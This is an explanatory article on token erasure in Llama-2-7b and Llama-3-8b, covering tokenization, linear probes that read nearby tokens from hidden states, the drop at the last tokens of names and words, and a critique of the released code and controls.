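# Token erasure as a sign of implicit vocabulary items in language models

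## Why a language model has to assemble words from tokens

Token erasure is a pattern in the internal activations of some large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models read text as tokens, units from a fixed list that are often only pieces of words. When a word or name spans several tokens, the model computes a vector at the last one. Within the early layers, that vector becomes a poor guide to the preceding tokens and even to the last token itself. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, reported the pattern in two models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They interpreted it as a trace of a process that turns arbitrary groups of tokens into units of meaning.

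A method based on token erasure produces a ranked list of candidates for the words, names and phrases that a model treats as single units. It cuts each document in a collection into spans of tokens and scores each span, with a high score when the erasure pattern appears inside it. It then collects the multi-token spans that occur more than once and ranks them by average score. Five hundred Wikipedia articles yielded about 1,800 token sequences for Llama-2-7b and about 900 for Llama-3-8b. "North Dakota", "Mediterranean" and "intermittently" are near the top of the Llama-2-7b list, but so is the fragment "enn State". There is no complete list of a model's units to check these candidates against.

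### Tokens

A model's developers fix its list of tokens before training, usually by byte-pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted this data compression technique to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts by treating each character in a body of text as a symbol. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. Suppose a tiny text contains "low" five times, "lot" three times and "new" twice. The pair l-o occurs eight times, so the first merge makes "lo". The second makes "low" and the third makes "lot". If the merging stops there, "low" and "lot" are single tokens and "new" remains in three pieces.

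Because the merges depend only on frequency, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often divides words where no English speaker would. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, where the underscore marks a preceding space. None of these tokens corresponds to "north" or "east". Capitalization also affects the split. "Hawaii" takes two tokens (`_Hawai`, `i`), while "hawaii" takes four (`_ha`, `w`, `ai`, `i`). Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, compared with about 32,000 for Llama-2-7b, so it can keep more words whole, but it still has to split rarer ones.

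Nearly all language models still split words this way, according to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026). The model must then recover the word from its pieces, which researchers call detokenization, and its predictions go wrong when it fails to do so. Busigin and Pinter showed this by giving Llama-2-7b the word "advanced", normally a single token, artificially split in two ways. After `_ad` and `vanced`, the predictions for the next token nearly matched those for the intact word and included continuations such as "technology". After `_advance` and `d`, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet".

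### Layers and hidden states

All the models in question are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, the token's embedding, and then updates the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers each. The vector at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, written $h_t^{(\ell)}$. One can picture the whole computation as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each layer adds two terms to what was there before:

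$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

The term $a_t^{(\ell)}$ comes from attention, which carries information between positions. The term $m_t^{(\ell)}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A hidden state need not preserve the token it started from, because the embedding is only the first term in the sum, and later layers can add to it, outweigh it or cancel it.

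Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden states at "Space" are therefore identical whether the text continues as "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station", and the model cannot single out the tower in Seattle at that point. "Space Needle" consists of the tokens "Space", "Need" and "le", so the name is complete only at "le". The model may still identify a name before its last token. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "The Eiff", which may be enough to pick out the Eiffel Tower before "el" and "Tower" appear. How early this happens depends on how common the name is and on the context.

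### Lexical items and the implicit vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues use a definition from applied linguistics, in which a lexical item is anything that functions as a single unit of meaning, such as a word ("northeastern"), a name ("Neil Young") or an idiom ("break a leg"). They add that lexical items are non-compositional, which means that one cannot predict the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts.

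Idioms and split words are non-compositional in different senses. Someone who knows only the three English words in "break a leg" can't work out what the phrase means. "Patrolling", another of the paper's examples, is regular English, "patrol" plus "-ing", but its meaning can't be worked out from `pat` and `rolling`, the tokens into which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits it. What counts as non-compositional for a model therefore depends partly on its tokenizer, and a word that one model must assemble may be a single token in another. Names are a mixed case because part of a name can be literal, as "Lake" is in "Lake Louise".

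If a model cannot work out a meaning from the parts, it must have stored that meaning in some form. The implicit vocabulary is the set of lexical items that a model has supposedly learned in this way, beyond its explicit list of tokens. It is hypothesized to exist in the model's weights and is not listed in any file. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, proposed much the same thing at about the same time and called it the "inner lexicon". They describe this lexicon as "soft" because several vectors combine to represent a word, and the model may retrieve the same word at more than one layer. An implicit vocabulary therefore need not be a table with one row per word.

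### Earlier evidence about last tokens

Interest in the last token of a name began with research on how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. A typical prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". They ran the model normally, then again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which damages the prediction. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), such noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored a single hidden state from the normal run. If this makes the right answer more probable again, that hidden state must contain information the answer depends on.

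The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of them. Meng and colleagues expected strong effects just before the answer, but the concentration of effects at the end of the subject's name was new. Most of the effect there came from the MLPs, which contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

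*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this extends to 17 other models. GPT and Llama models again showed a large contribution from early MLPs. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention at the subject's last token mattered more. Early attention had also shown an effect in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) conjectured in passing that this effect "likely reflects" the model recognizing the pieces of the subject's name and chunking them together.

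In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the hidden state at a subject's last token contains, which restoring the state does not reveal. They converted the state into a ranking of the model's tokens, as if it had come from the final layer, and took the top 50. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the share at the subject's first token or at the token just after the name. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so the layers must have added most of this material.

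Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment. They switched off parts of the network in turn and found that the early MLPs were its main source. The enrichment builds up at the last token of the name because, as explained above, only that position can draw on all the others in the name. Their measure counts words related to the subject, so it doesn't show whether one could still read the tokens of the name itself from the same hidden state.

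In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. They trained models with a modified MLP that makes more neurons interpretable, and looked at the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Many neurons in early layers responded at the end of a multi-token word. One fired on "ing" when it followed "Trend" to form "Trending". According to Feucht and colleagues' summary, others fired on the last tokens of famous people's names, compound words and LaTeX typesetting commands. Neurons near the output helped turn words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more probable, which helps the model write "stragglers" token by token. Elhage and colleagues called the early process "de-tokenization" and the late one "re-tokenization", and described this account as very preliminary. They later grew more doubtful of this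 way of judging neurons, because the passages that activate a neuron most strongly give little information about its behaviour at weaker activations.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia, a family of openly available models, for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meanings are quite different from those of their separate words. They looked for neurons that fired on the pair but not on either word in other contexts, and found many that were almost perfect detectors by this test. A further difficulty is that these neurons also fired on a great variety of unrelated phrases in a much wider body of text. Several neurons together still carry the information. For example, the summed activity of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination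 in the data.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a "pseudo-vocabulary" that might be extremely large, perhaps including all common sequences of tokens. It would then have far more entries than a layer has neurons, so one could not list them by checking what each neuron responds to. Compiling the list would require some other signal, and the hidden state at the last token was an obvious place to look for one.

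Feucht and colleagues credit the result of Meng and colleagues with leading them to ask whether the hidden state at "Wars", if it represents the whole name "Star Wars", also stores some representation of "Star". This seemed likely, because the model can't distinguish the film from other wars until attention brings information from "Star" to "Wars". They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a nearby token from a hidden state, and tested them on the last tokens of names. They found "the opposite of what we expected". By around layer 10, both the preceding tokens and the current token had become harder to recover from these hidden states.

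## Training probes to read nearby tokens from a hidden state

The probes behind this finding are very simple. A linear probe is a single matrix that multiplies a hidden state and returns one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. In both Llama models the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The probe returns 32,000 scores for Llama-2-7b and 128,256 for Llama-3-8b, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

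$$z = Wh, \qquad P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is the matrix, $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each token has its own row in $W$, and its score is high when $h$ points in roughly the same direction as that row.

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers and the vocabulary only three tokens, "Star", "Cold" and "the", whose rows in $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A probe has to name the token before "Wars", and the hidden state at "Wars" is (2, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and −2, and the softmax gives "Star" 72 per cent, "Cold" 27 per cent and "the" 1 per cent, so the probe predicts "Star". To train the probe, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, collect its hidden states, and adjust $W$, but not the language model, until the right tokens get high probabilities.

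Feucht and colleagues write $p_i^{(\ell)}$ for the probe that takes the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ and predicts token $t+i$, where $i$ is the offset. For example, $p_{-1}^{(5)}$ predicts the previous token from layer 5, and $p_0^{(5)}$ predicts the current token from the same layer. They trained probes for offsets from −3 to 1 at each of the 32 layers, which they number from 0 to 31, and also on the embedding, which they call layer −1, and the final output, layer 32. That makes 34 × 5 = 170 probes per model.

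The results for some cells of this grid are easy to predict. At layer −1, the hidden state is the current token's embedding, so the current-token probe only has to identify the token from its embedding. The previous-token probe has no context at this layer, so it can at best learn which token usually comes before the current one. At layer 32, the next-token probe has the same task as the language model, which predicts the next token with a matrix of the same shape as the probe.

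### Settings and cost

Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They used AdamW, a standard optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 4, and went through the sample 16 times. They chose these settings by random search, comparing results on a separate sample of 279,000 tokens. Each probe took six to eight hours to train on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. At that rate, training the full grid for one model takes 1,020 to 1,360 hours, or six to eight weeks on a single card.

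In the code that Feucht (2024) released, the batch size counts documents, not tokens, and each document is cut off after 512 tokens. By default, the code accumulates gradients over 30 batches before updating the weights, so each update uses 120 documents. If the training file holds 1,000 documents, as its name suggests, a probe gets eight updates per pass and 128 in all. Having so few updates may be why such a high learning rate worked. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page from David Bau's research group, recommends starting at 0.001, a hundredth of the rate used here.

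The probes have no bias term. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the usual form, $Wh + b$, where $b$ adds a fixed amount to each token's score. This lets a probe favour common tokens regardless of the hidden state. Without a bias, the probe has to get the same effect from what all the hidden states have in common, which is probably a small handicap.

The training script defaults to eight passes and one document per batch, so running it unchanged produces somewhat different probes. Most users don't need to train their own, because the repository *footprints*, by the user sfeucht on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has trained probes for both models under the permissive MIT licence. At four bytes per weight, a Llama-2-7b probe takes about 0.5 gigabytes and a Llama-3-8b probe about 2.1.

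### Many weights and few examples

Those file sizes follow from the number of weights. A Llama-2-7b probe has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, and a Llama-3-8b probe has about 525 million. The training set has 428,000 tokens, so there are roughly 300 weights per token for Llama-2-7b and 1,200 for Llama-3-8b. Probes this large can fit chance patterns in their training text, so their accuracy is informative only on text they were not trained on.

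The examples are also spread very unevenly. On average, a token in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary is the right answer about 13 times in a sample of this size, and a token in Llama-3-8b's about three times. But commas and "the" take up thousands of examples, and many tokens don't occur at all. This matters because each row of the matrix learns separately. If $y$ is the right answer for a hidden state $h$, the gradient of the training loss for the row $w_v$ is

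$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_v}\bigl(-\log P(y)\bigr) = \bigl(P(v) - \mathbb{1}[v=y]\bigr)\,h$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Each training step moves the row against this gradient. The row of the right token moves towards $h$, and every other row moves away from it. If a token is never the right answer, its row only ever moves away. The probe will then almost never predict that token, even from a hidden state that carries a clear trace of it.

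Rare tokens would lower a probe's accuracy at every layer, and they could also make it fall faster with depth than it does for common tokens. At the embedding, a token's vector is always the same, so the probe may learn it from one example. In later layers the vector varies with context, and one or two examples may not show what its occurrences have in common. Names often contain rare tokens, so this could make the drop steeper for names.

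Feucht and colleagues also checked whether the probes had seen too few names in training. They counted how often the token sequences in their test data occurred in the training text, and found similar rates for names and for everything else, with a median of zero for both. Names still showed the effect after they removed the few sequences outside names that occurred often. The probes were therefore not simply recalling familiar sequences when they did well outside names. However, this comparison does not control for the frequency of individual tokens, which determines how much training each row gets.

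A different design avoids most of this problem. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes that turn a hidden state into another vector of the same length. They scored each token by how similar its input embedding is to that vector. For a model as wide as Llama-2-7b, such a probe needs about 17 million weights, regardless of vocabulary size. All tokens share those weights, so the probe can identify a token that was never the right answer in training. However, the probe is less flexible because it can't learn a separate direction for each token.

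### The baseline on ordinary text

Feucht and colleagues tested the Llama-2-7b probes on 273,000 unseen tokens from the Pile. Accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose, as one would expect of a model that outputs a prediction of the next token.

Because of this decline, a fall in accuracy at the last token of a name is notable only if it is larger than the fall at other tokens. Suppose that between layers 1 and 9, accuracy in predicting the previous token fell from 90 to 40 per cent at the last tokens of names (the figures are invented). If it fell from 90 to 80 per cent at other tokens, 40 of the 50 points would need a special explanation. If it fell from 90 to 45 per cent at other tokens, only 5 points would.

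The baseline also has to come from the same model, because its shape varies between models. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained a small 12-layer transformer and measured how well probes could recover the previous token at each layer. The probes' loss, which is the average negative log probability they gave to the right token, rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. This means the geometric mean of that probability fell from about 12 per cent to 2 per cent. Recovery of the previous token can therefore drop abruptly on ordinary text, with no special connection to words or names.

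Rizwan and colleagues found yet another pattern across layers for the current token, in models that included Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. Their probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which covers several models and languages, also reports that lexical identity is easier to read in early layers than in later ones. An overall decline from early to late layers seems to be common, but it is not always as smooth as in Llama-2-7b.

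Even in Llama-2-7b, the average over 273,000 tokens could decline smoothly if each token became unreadable suddenly, but at different layers. The Pile sample also includes the last tokens of words and names, so any sharp drop in those tokens lowers the baseline too. In their main tests, Feucht and colleagues make a cleaner comparison between last tokens and all the other tokens in the same text.

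### How the measurements can mislead

A probe can predict the right previous token even when the hidden state holds no trace of it. "York" often follows "New", so a probe that detects "York" can often be right by predicting "New" every time "York" appears. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that probes may exploit such shallow heuristics, and recommends controlled tests. The grid already includes one such test. A probe trained on the embedding can only use the current token, so its accuracy measures how well nearby tokens can be guessed from that token alone. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses the same control in a study of whether hidden states encode how much text a model has left to write. The embedding probe did far worse than a probe on all the layers, so the current token alone could not explain the result. Feucht's code also contains a function that tabulates which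 tokens precede which in the training text, but the main test script never calls it.

Another common control is to give each token or word a random label and train a second probe on those labels. Researchers call the gap between the two probes' accuracies selectivity. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that linear probes can do well on such random tasks, so high accuracy alone may be weak evidence about the representation. This control is of little use for a current-token probe, though. If each token swaps labels with another, the probe can solve the new task by reordering the rows of its matrix, so it would do equally well on both tasks however clearly the hidden state represented the token.

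The choice of training text brings a different risk. Feucht and colleagues trained each probe on tokens of all kinds, so it learned whatever encoding works for most of them. If the last token of a name represented the previous token in some other way, a probe trained on general text could miss it where a probe trained on names would not. Using the general probe allows both groups to be measured with the same probe, but it only tests whether a token is readable in the usual way.

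The scoring method also matters. Top-1 accuracy, which Feucht and colleagues plot, counts a prediction as right only if the correct token has the highest probability. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the runner-up has 0.3, accuracy doesn't change. If it then slips to 0.35 while a rival rises to 0.36, the prediction becomes wrong. Accuracy can therefore miss a large change or exaggerate a small one. Probabilities avoid this problem, and Feucht and colleagues use them later to score spans, but an overfitted probe can be far too confident. Rizwan and colleagues report both accuracy and loss, which makes it easier to see whether a dip in the curve depends on the measure.

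Comparisons between layers assume that the probes at those layers learned equally well. Each layer has its own probe, and *Emergent Manifold Separability* lists the optimizer, regularization and early stopping among the choices that affect probe accuracy. The magnitude of the hidden states may matter too, because it usually grows through the network, and the same change in weights has a larger effect on the scores when the inputs are larger. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes probes trained on standardized activations, which removes most such differences in scale. Feucht's code does not standardize the hidden states. Differences in scale could therefore change the shape of a curve across layers, but they would do so for all tokens, so they are less likely to distort a comparison between two groups of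 tokens at the same layer.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which vector it reads. Feucht and colleagues used the running sum after each layer rather than the term that attention adds to it. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probes for a word's identity had an accuracy of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the running sum in the middle layers, but only about 0.2 to 0.4 on the output of attention alone. Low accuracy on one component would therefore be weak evidence that the hidden state as a whole had stopped representing the word.

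Feucht and colleagues number layers from 0, so their layer 9 is the model's tenth layer. Kim numbers them from 1 and counts the embedding as level 0, which would make the same layer number 10. According to the code, layer 32 in the Llama grid is the output of layer 31 after the model's final normalization, a rescaling step, rather than an additional layer. Any change between the last two points of a curve therefore comes from that step or from the training of the probes.

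The tokenizer also puts a start-of-text token at the beginning of every document. This marker is the previous token for the first real token, and previous-token probes recover it at high rates. Such cases are rare in long documents but common in short prompts, and 55 per cent of the factual prompts that Feucht and colleagues tested begin with the name. They therefore excluded these cases when they plotted previous-token accuracy for the first tokens of names. The code also excludes the trivial case in which a current-token probe would identify the marker from its own hidden state.

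High accuracy on unseen text shows that a single matrix can recover a token from the hidden state, provided guessing can't explain the result. It doesn't show that the model uses that information. Bau Lab's course page gives the hypothetical example of a probe that counts the vowels in a sentence with 95 per cent accuracy, though the model probably never uses the count. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the token may be gone or may be present in a form that this matrix can't read.

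## Testing for the drop at the last token

Feucht and colleagues tested their probes on the last tokens of three kinds of expression: the subjects of factual statements, ordinary words that span several tokens, and names in Wikipedia articles. In each test they ran the probes on every token of the text and compared accuracy at last tokens with accuracy at the others. In all three tests and both models, accuracy fell steeply in the early layers at last tokens but not at the other tokens.

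| Test | Source of the text | Cases for Llama-2-7b | Cases for Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of facts | CounterFact prompts that the model answers correctly | 5,063 | 5,495 |
| Multi-token words | 500 Wikipedia articles | 80,606 | 91,935 |
| Multi-token names | The same 500 articles | 36,723 | 36,723 |

### Subjects of factual prompts

CounterFact is a dataset of unfinished factual statements that Meng and colleagues released with their work on GPT-2 XL. One example is "Mount Passel is in", which should continue with "Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which selects subjects the model probably knows. The selection is imperfect because a model can sometimes answer correctly without knowing the subject, for instance by guessing a person's native language from the surname alone.

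They also took pairs of a work and its creator from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They wrote these albums, films and series into prompts and filtered the prompts in the same way, which brought the totals to 12,135 for Llama-2-7b and 13,995 for Llama-3-8b, more than half of them from Wikidata. It is unclear which set produced the published curves. The counts printed with the plots, 5,063 and 5,495, match the original CounterFact prompts alone, but according to Feucht's notes on the released code, all the CounterFact tests used the expanded file. The difference could matter because titles such as "Star Wars" often consist of whole words, while many names of people and places break into fragments.

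The filter for correct answers doesn't work in the released script. The script applies it only to a file called `counterfact_expandeds.csv`, with a stray "s", but doesn't accept a file of that name. It therefore tests every prompt, including those the model gets wrong. The counts in the paper do reflect a filter, so someone may have introduced the error later.

At the last token of a subject, accuracy falls steeply between layer 1 and about layer 9, both for the current token, such as "Wars", and for the preceding tokens, such as "Star". The effect does not concern the next token. Feucht and colleagues published the accuracies only as curves, without a single figure for the size of the drop, so their evidence is the shapes of those curves and the gap between the two groups.

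Curves for offsets −2 and −3 mix two cases when they average over all subjects. In "Star Wars", offset −2 is the token before the name, but in a four-token name it is still part of the name. Feucht's code also records accuracy separately for names whose length exactly fits the offset (two tokens for −1, three for −2 and four for −3). For these names, the probe always predicts the first token from the last.

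The comparison tokens in CounterFact are also unusually easy to predict. The prompts follow a limited number of templates, so most tokens outside the subjects are common words in familiar combinations. A probe can often predict from "in" that the previous token was "is", but it is less likely to predict the first part of a name. This makes the gap between the groups look larger than it would in ordinary prose.

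### Words and names in running text

Feucht and colleagues also ran tests on a sample of 500 English Wikipedia articles, about 256,000 tokens, which they split at white space to find the words. They expected a model to treat the pieces of "northeastern" much as it treats those of "Eiffel Tower", and the curves for multi-token words showed the same early fall at last tokens. The effect is therefore not confined to names or to prompts that ask for a fact.

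For names, they used spaCy, an open-source library that labels people, places, organizations and other entities in text. They removed seven classes that involve numbers: percentages, dates, times, cardinal numbers, ordinal numbers, sums of money and quantities. They did this because Llama-2-7b's vocabulary has a separate token for each digit from 0 to 9, so they thought the model might process strings of digits differently. The remaining names showed the same drop in both models. These names occur in full articles, so the short CounterFact templates can't be the cause of the drop.

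The number of cases reported for the Wikipedia tests seems too high for the size of the sample. A multi-token word has at least two tokens, so 80,606 last tokens would require at least 161,212 tokens, or 63 per cent of the text. For Llama-3-8b, 91,935 last tokens would require at least 72 per cent. The rest of the text would have to include all the punctuation, numbers and short words like "the" and "of". The captions may count all the tokens in multi-token words, not just the last ones, in which case 80,606 would be a more plausible 31 per cent of the text. The count for names is also odd, because it is identical for two models whose tokenizers split text differently. Feucht's code saves a result for each token but does not show how the totals were calculated. An error in the totals would not change the curves, but the samples may be much smaller than they appear.

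### Position, length and training

Unlike an ordinary token, the last token in a name is part of a name, is often a rare fragment, and completes the name. Feucht and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of completing the name by dividing the tokens of CounterFact subjects into first, middle and last. If every token in a name became hard to read, the curves for all three positions should fall alike. They did not, which suggests that the end of the name is the important factor.

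Feucht and colleagues state in the plot's caption and the main text that only last tokens show the effect, but in the appendix they write that the drop "still exists" at first and middle tokens, though it is less drastic. A mild drop at middle tokens would not be surprising, because a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after "The Eiff", and whatever happens at the end of a name could then begin early. But the milder drop might also come from something that all tokens in names share, such as their rarity, which would then also explain part of the drop at last tokens.

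At the first token of a name, where the previous token lies outside the name, the probes' accuracy for the previous token held steady or even rose through the layers. Single-token subjects, whose only token is both first and last, gave a similar result. Previous-token accuracy at these subjects was near 100 per cent, higher than at tokens outside subjects, even after Feucht and colleagues excluded cases where the previous token was the start-of-text marker. Subjects of two and three tokens showed the usual drop.

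The previous token therefore apparently becomes unreadable at the last token of a name only if it belongs to the same name. This is the best evidence that the effect depends on where names begin and end, though the templates probably raise the figure of nearly 100 per cent. In a prompt like "The capital of France is", the token before the subject is "of", which is among the easiest tokens for a probe to learn. A fairer test would use one-token names in ordinary articles, where the preceding words vary more.

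Feucht and colleagues also considered whether the probes had been trained on too few examples of the tokens in names. They gave two reasons for rejecting this explanation for Llama-2-7b. First, they wrote that no significant drop occurs at first and middle tokens, where poorly trained probes should also fail. This argument relies on the stronger of their two descriptions of the curves for those tokens. The comparison with middle tokens is more useful than the one with first tokens, because middle tokens, like last tokens, are often fragments, whereas many first tokens are whole words.

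Their second reason was the frequency check from the previous section, which found that sequences from names and from other text were about equally common in the probes' training data. Feucht's code for this check counts pairs made up of the current token and the token at the relevant offset, ignoring anything in between. This is sensible, since a probe could memorize such pairs. At offset 0, however, a bug leaves the list of pairs empty, so the count is zero for every token. If Feucht and colleagues used this version, the check covers the preceding tokens but not the current one.

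A stricter control would compare the same token in different positions. For example, "Wars" is the last token of "Star Wars" but the first of "Wars of the Roses". If the current-token probe failed at "Wars" only in "Star Wars", the failure could not be due to the token's rarity or to how well its row in the probe was trained. None of the published controls makes this comparison. The plots by position and by length also cover only CounterFact subjects in Llama-2-7b. For multi-token words, and for Llama-3-8b in general, the evidence is the contrast between last tokens and all other tokens.

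### How the code labels multi-token words

The count of multi-token words is 14 per cent higher for Llama-3-8b than for Llama-2-7b, even though Llama-3-8b's larger vocabulary should leave fewer words split into several tokens. The way the code finds these words could be part of the reason.

The test script strips punctuation and digits from each article, splits the text at white space and tokenizes each distinct word by itself. It lists every word that yields more than one token. A second file, `training.py`, tokenizes each listed word by itself again, searches the articles for that exact sequence of tokens and marks each match as a multi-token word.

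Most words in the articles follow a space, and a tokenizer may split a word differently depending on whether a space precedes it. This seems harmless for Llama-2-7b, because its tokenizer gives the isolated word "northeastern" the same initial underscore that the word would have after a space. If Llama-3-8b's tokenizer does not do the equivalent, the labels could be wrong in two ways. If a word has three tokens after a space but a different three in isolation, the search would miss it, and its last token would end up in the comparison group. The tokens of an isolated word might also match the middle of a longer word, and the code would then mark a last token where no word ends.

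Mislabelling is thus possible for Llama-3-8b, and it could raise or lower the count. The repository does not include the tokenizer, so the code alone can't show whether it happened, but tokenizing a few hundred words with and without a preceding space would. The same search marks the CounterFact subjects and the spaCy names, so any error would affect all three tests.

For both models, the code also treats neighbouring marked words as one span, so when two multi-token words stand side by side, it counts only the end of the second as a last token. This lowers the number of last tokens, which makes the high totals even harder to explain. It also puts the first word's last token in the group of other tokens.

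Errors of this kind mostly blur the distinction between the two groups, which should shrink the gap between their curves, so they are unlikely to have produced the drop. But they could have left Llama-3-8b with an unrepresentative selection of words, such as those that follow a bracket or a line break instead of a space.

### Other models and languages

The finding comes from two tests on running English text and one on a set of English prompts, all using two Llama models of similar size. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other model family and no larger Llama model. Their training script accepts Pythia-6.9b, which is from another family, but their test script does not, and the paper reports no results for it. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication in another model family, size or language.

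Two related studies cover other model families. One of them, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), examined how models copy text that appeared earlier in a prompt. It tested OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b as well as the two Llama models. It found that some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, help to copy whole words and names. These heads tend to attend to the last token of the item they copy. In all four models, the largest effects of single heads were at least three times as large on the later tokens of a name as on the later tokens of a random sequence. Last tokens therefore seem to have a special role outside the Llama family, but this does not show that the earlier tokens become unreadable there.

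In the other study, Busigin and Pinter traced detokenization in twelve models from eight families. They used only words that normally have a single token and split them artificially, so their sample excludes the names and rare words used in the erasure tests. They also found that the number of layers involved varies with how a model encodes token positions. Anyone replicating the erasure tests in a new family would therefore have to look at the whole curve across layers. Comparing only layers 1 and 9, which suits the two Llama models, might miss the drop or catch only part of it.

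Rizwan and colleagues studied how readability changes for tokens in general in newer models. They trained current-token probes on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and on two models that convert text into vectors for search. The mid-network low in accuracy described in the previous section lies at roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the models' depth. In Llama-2-7b, the drop at last tokens is over after ten of the 32 layers, or about 31 per cent of the depth. The two patterns may have different causes, but Rizwan and colleagues did not separate last tokens from the rest, so their averages could hide a steeper fall at the ends of words.

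They also tested whether shared wording still affects a model's representations in these layers. They took a prompt such as "Justin Fleming was originally from", a paraphrase ("Justin Fleming was native to") and a similarly worded prompt about someone else ("Andrew Durante is originally from"). They turned each prompt into one vector, either by averaging the hidden states or by taking the last one. The model passed if the prompt and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third prompt. Failures were most common in the same middle layers where the probes were least accurate at identifying tokens. Wording can still shape a model's representation of a sentence even where a linear probe recovers the individual tokens poorly. The test used whole sentences, so it does not show whether wording has a similar effect at the end of a single word.

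Kim offers a possible reason for the general decline in information about the previous token. Kim also trained models with one stream of hidden states to store the context and another to predict the next token. In one of these models, the probe's loss for the previous token was still low, at 2.03, in the top layer of the storage stream. In the prediction stream, it rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the loss for the next token fell. An ordinary transformer uses one stream for both jobs, so it may lose information about earlier tokens as it computes its prediction. But every position has to predict a next token, so this explanation would need a further assumption to account for a steeper decline at the ends of words and names than elsewhere.

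### Unfamiliar and invented names

Feucht and colleagues say their analysis is limited to known entities, and they leave open what happens with plausible fictional towns or people who are not famous. No one appears to have published an erasure test on such names, though the result would help determine what the drop means. The drop should be small for invented names if it occurs because the model retrieves a stored item, but about as large as for real names if it comes from something the model does at the end of any string of word fragments.

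The Wikipedia tests are somewhat relevant because Feucht and colleagues did not filter those articles by what the models know. One article is about a little-known Paralympic swimmer named Sweetapple, from St George, Queensland. But the curves average over all names and words, so a strong effect for famous names could hide a weak one for obscure names.

A rough test would need no new data. Feucht's code refers to a column in the CounterFact file that marks which prompts each model answers correctly, so one could run the existing probes on the subjects of both correctly and incorrectly answered prompts and compare the drops. A wrong answer does not prove that a name is unfamiliar, so invented names would give a clearer result, especially if they matched the real names in token count and final token.

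*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) includes a similar control but uses a different method. The paper trains an additional vector that prompts the language model to write out a full name from the hidden state at the name's last token. It repeats this with random three-token sequences in place of names, each ending at the end of a word. An erasure test on such sequences would show whether the drop needs a real lexical item or only the end of a word.

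They concluded that models generally do not store the whole name at its last token. They recovered "France", a single token, much more easily than they recovered "Mandelbrot" from its final token, "t". This broadly agrees with the low accuracy of the linear probes. However, they recovered names best from the middle layers, which in Llama-2-7b come after the drop in the linear probes' accuracy on preceding tokens.

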